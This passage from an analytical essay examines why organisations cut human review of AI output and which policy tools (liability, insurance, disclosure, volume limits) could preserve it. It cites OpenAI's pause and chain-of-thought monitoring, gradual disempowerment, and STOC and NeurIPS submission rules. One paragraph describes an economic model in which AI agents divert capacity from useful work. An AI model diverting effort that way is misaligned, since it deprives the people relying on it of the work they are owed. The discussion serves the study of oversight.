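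In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, OpenAI also announced that it was expanding its monitoring of models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work.

OpenAI paused for two weeks without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic said in August that it saw no need to slow down, so at least one major competitor kept going. This is evidence against the view that no AI company can slow down alone, which Semafor attributes to the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But a two-week pause is much easier for a company to manage than an indefinite one.

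OpenAI was also responding to a breach and alarming test results. Commonwealth Bank and Klarna changed course after problems became obvious. A company is less likely to pay for more checking when nobody has noticed its errors, and its resolve may fade if a year passes without another incident. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would apply even when nothing had recently gone wrong.

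### Competition and human influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry about competition to society as a whole. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose bargaining power, even if no AI system tries to seize control.

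Competition speeds up the shift away from human decisions. A company that waits for people to decide may lose to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind another country. The effects can also reinforce each other. For example, companies that employ few people could use their profits to lobby against rules that would keep people in charge.

Critics reply that people can lose their jobs as reviewers without losing control. Shareholders direct companies they don't work for, and voters can tax or regulate businesses whose output they never read. If AI systems faithfully serve their users, they could also warn people that they are losing influence and help them respond. But faithful AI doesn't remove competitive pressure. An owner whose AI assistant recommends keeping human reviewers may still dismiss them because a rival has dismissed its own.

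How firms treat editors and testers is only indirect evidence about this larger claim. A newspaper that dismisses its editors shows that an organization can give up a human check, but its readers and owners can still make it change course.

Markets can also restrain AI to some extent. In Pinter's model, when AI agents divert capacity from useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less because they partly value profit. This restraint leaves workers with lower wages, and it can fail. A growing risk of a shared loss makes useful work less rewarding, and the economy can get stuck with a high level of diversion. Pinter asked AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates put the economy in a state with little diversion. This is weak reassurance because the estimates came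 from the kind of system being modeled.

### What could keep review in place

Liability, insurance, disclosure and limits on volume could all protect review when budgets tighten, but they work in different ways. The publisher in the earlier example finds serious errors in 2 percent of its AI drafts. Each review costs $20 and is worth $12 to the publisher, so it has a reason to cut review.

| Measure | Value of a review to the publisher |
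|---|---|
| None; the publisher pays for half the harm | $12 |
| Liability for all the harm | $24 |
| Insurance with a premium that reflects review | $12 |
| Insurance with the same premium either way | $0 |
| Disclosure, if readers pay $10 more for a reviewed article | $22 |
| A limit on the number of articles | $12 |

Liability directly changes the publisher's incentive. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make companies pay for rare but severe harms, so that careful companies don't lose out to reckless ones. Such rules work poorly when victims can't trace the harm, or when individual losses are so small, as with Air Canada's chatbot, that few victims would sue. They also can't make a company pay more than it has, so they are weakest for catastrophes.

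Insurance can make the cost of harm visible to a company sooner, though it doesn't increase the harm that the company pays for. A publisher that dismisses its editors might not face a lawsuit for two years, but if its insurer raises the premium immediately, the cost appears in the same budget as the savings. To set the premium this way, the insurer has to know how much reviewing the publisher does. If the premium is the same whether or not the publisher reviews, insurance removes its financial reason to do so. Insurers would also struggle to cover a catastrophe that produced claims from many companies at once.

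Disclosure would let customers and investors reward careful companies, but only if it covered reviewers' hours, the amount of output and some measure of the errors caught. AI developers already disclose other information. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, for example, includes six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior by the company's models, but such reports can't show how much behavior went unexamined. Williams and Freund say Anthropic largely grades its own homework, because it sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest it could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which outsiders could verify more easily. Staffing would still have to rise with the amount of AI activity to keep review intensity steady.

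Unverified disclosure may stop working when volume rises sharply. NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, found that authors' declarations were not enough to police AI-generated position papers because so many submissions appeared to break its rules. It now requires an audit trail from authors whose papers show significant AI involvement (NeurIPS, 2026).

A limit on volume protects reviewers' time but doesn't change their incentive to review. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted one for 2027. Its 99-member program committee expected AI to bring many more papers, including some whose authors didn't understand them. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, each author can submit at most five papers, and the committee considers the rule an experiment. The conference's call for papers lets authors request exceptions.

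The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions. The 2027 list had 1,665 papers, slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought it reasonable to expect. If the committee's total reviewing time hasn't grown, each paper gets about half as much as before. There might have been more submissions without the limit on papers per author, but such a limit can't control the total when more people submit. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, allows 20 papers per author, but only one for those who have never published at a major conference in the field, according to its submission policies. Its submissions still tripled, from 20,000 to 60,000.

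STOC also requires authors to make their submissions public, put their names on them and record a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work. The video makes it harder to submit a paper that the author doesn't understand. Unlike the limit, it adds work for every paper, however many authors there are. A publisher could similarly require the person who submits an AI draft to explain where each important fact came from.

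A limit tied to reviewing time would protect review more reliably than a limit per author. The publisher in the first example could then release only the 100 articles a week that its two editors had time to edit properly, unless it hired more editors or showed that a faster method caught as many errors. Few publishers would accept such a limit voluntarily while their rivals published without one, so a contract or regulator would probably have to impose it. STOC can set limits because researchers compete for places at the conference, and it doesn't lose revenue to a rival when it rejects a paper. OpenAI accepted a temporary limit of this kind when it held back its largest training run and used smaller runs to test its safeguards.
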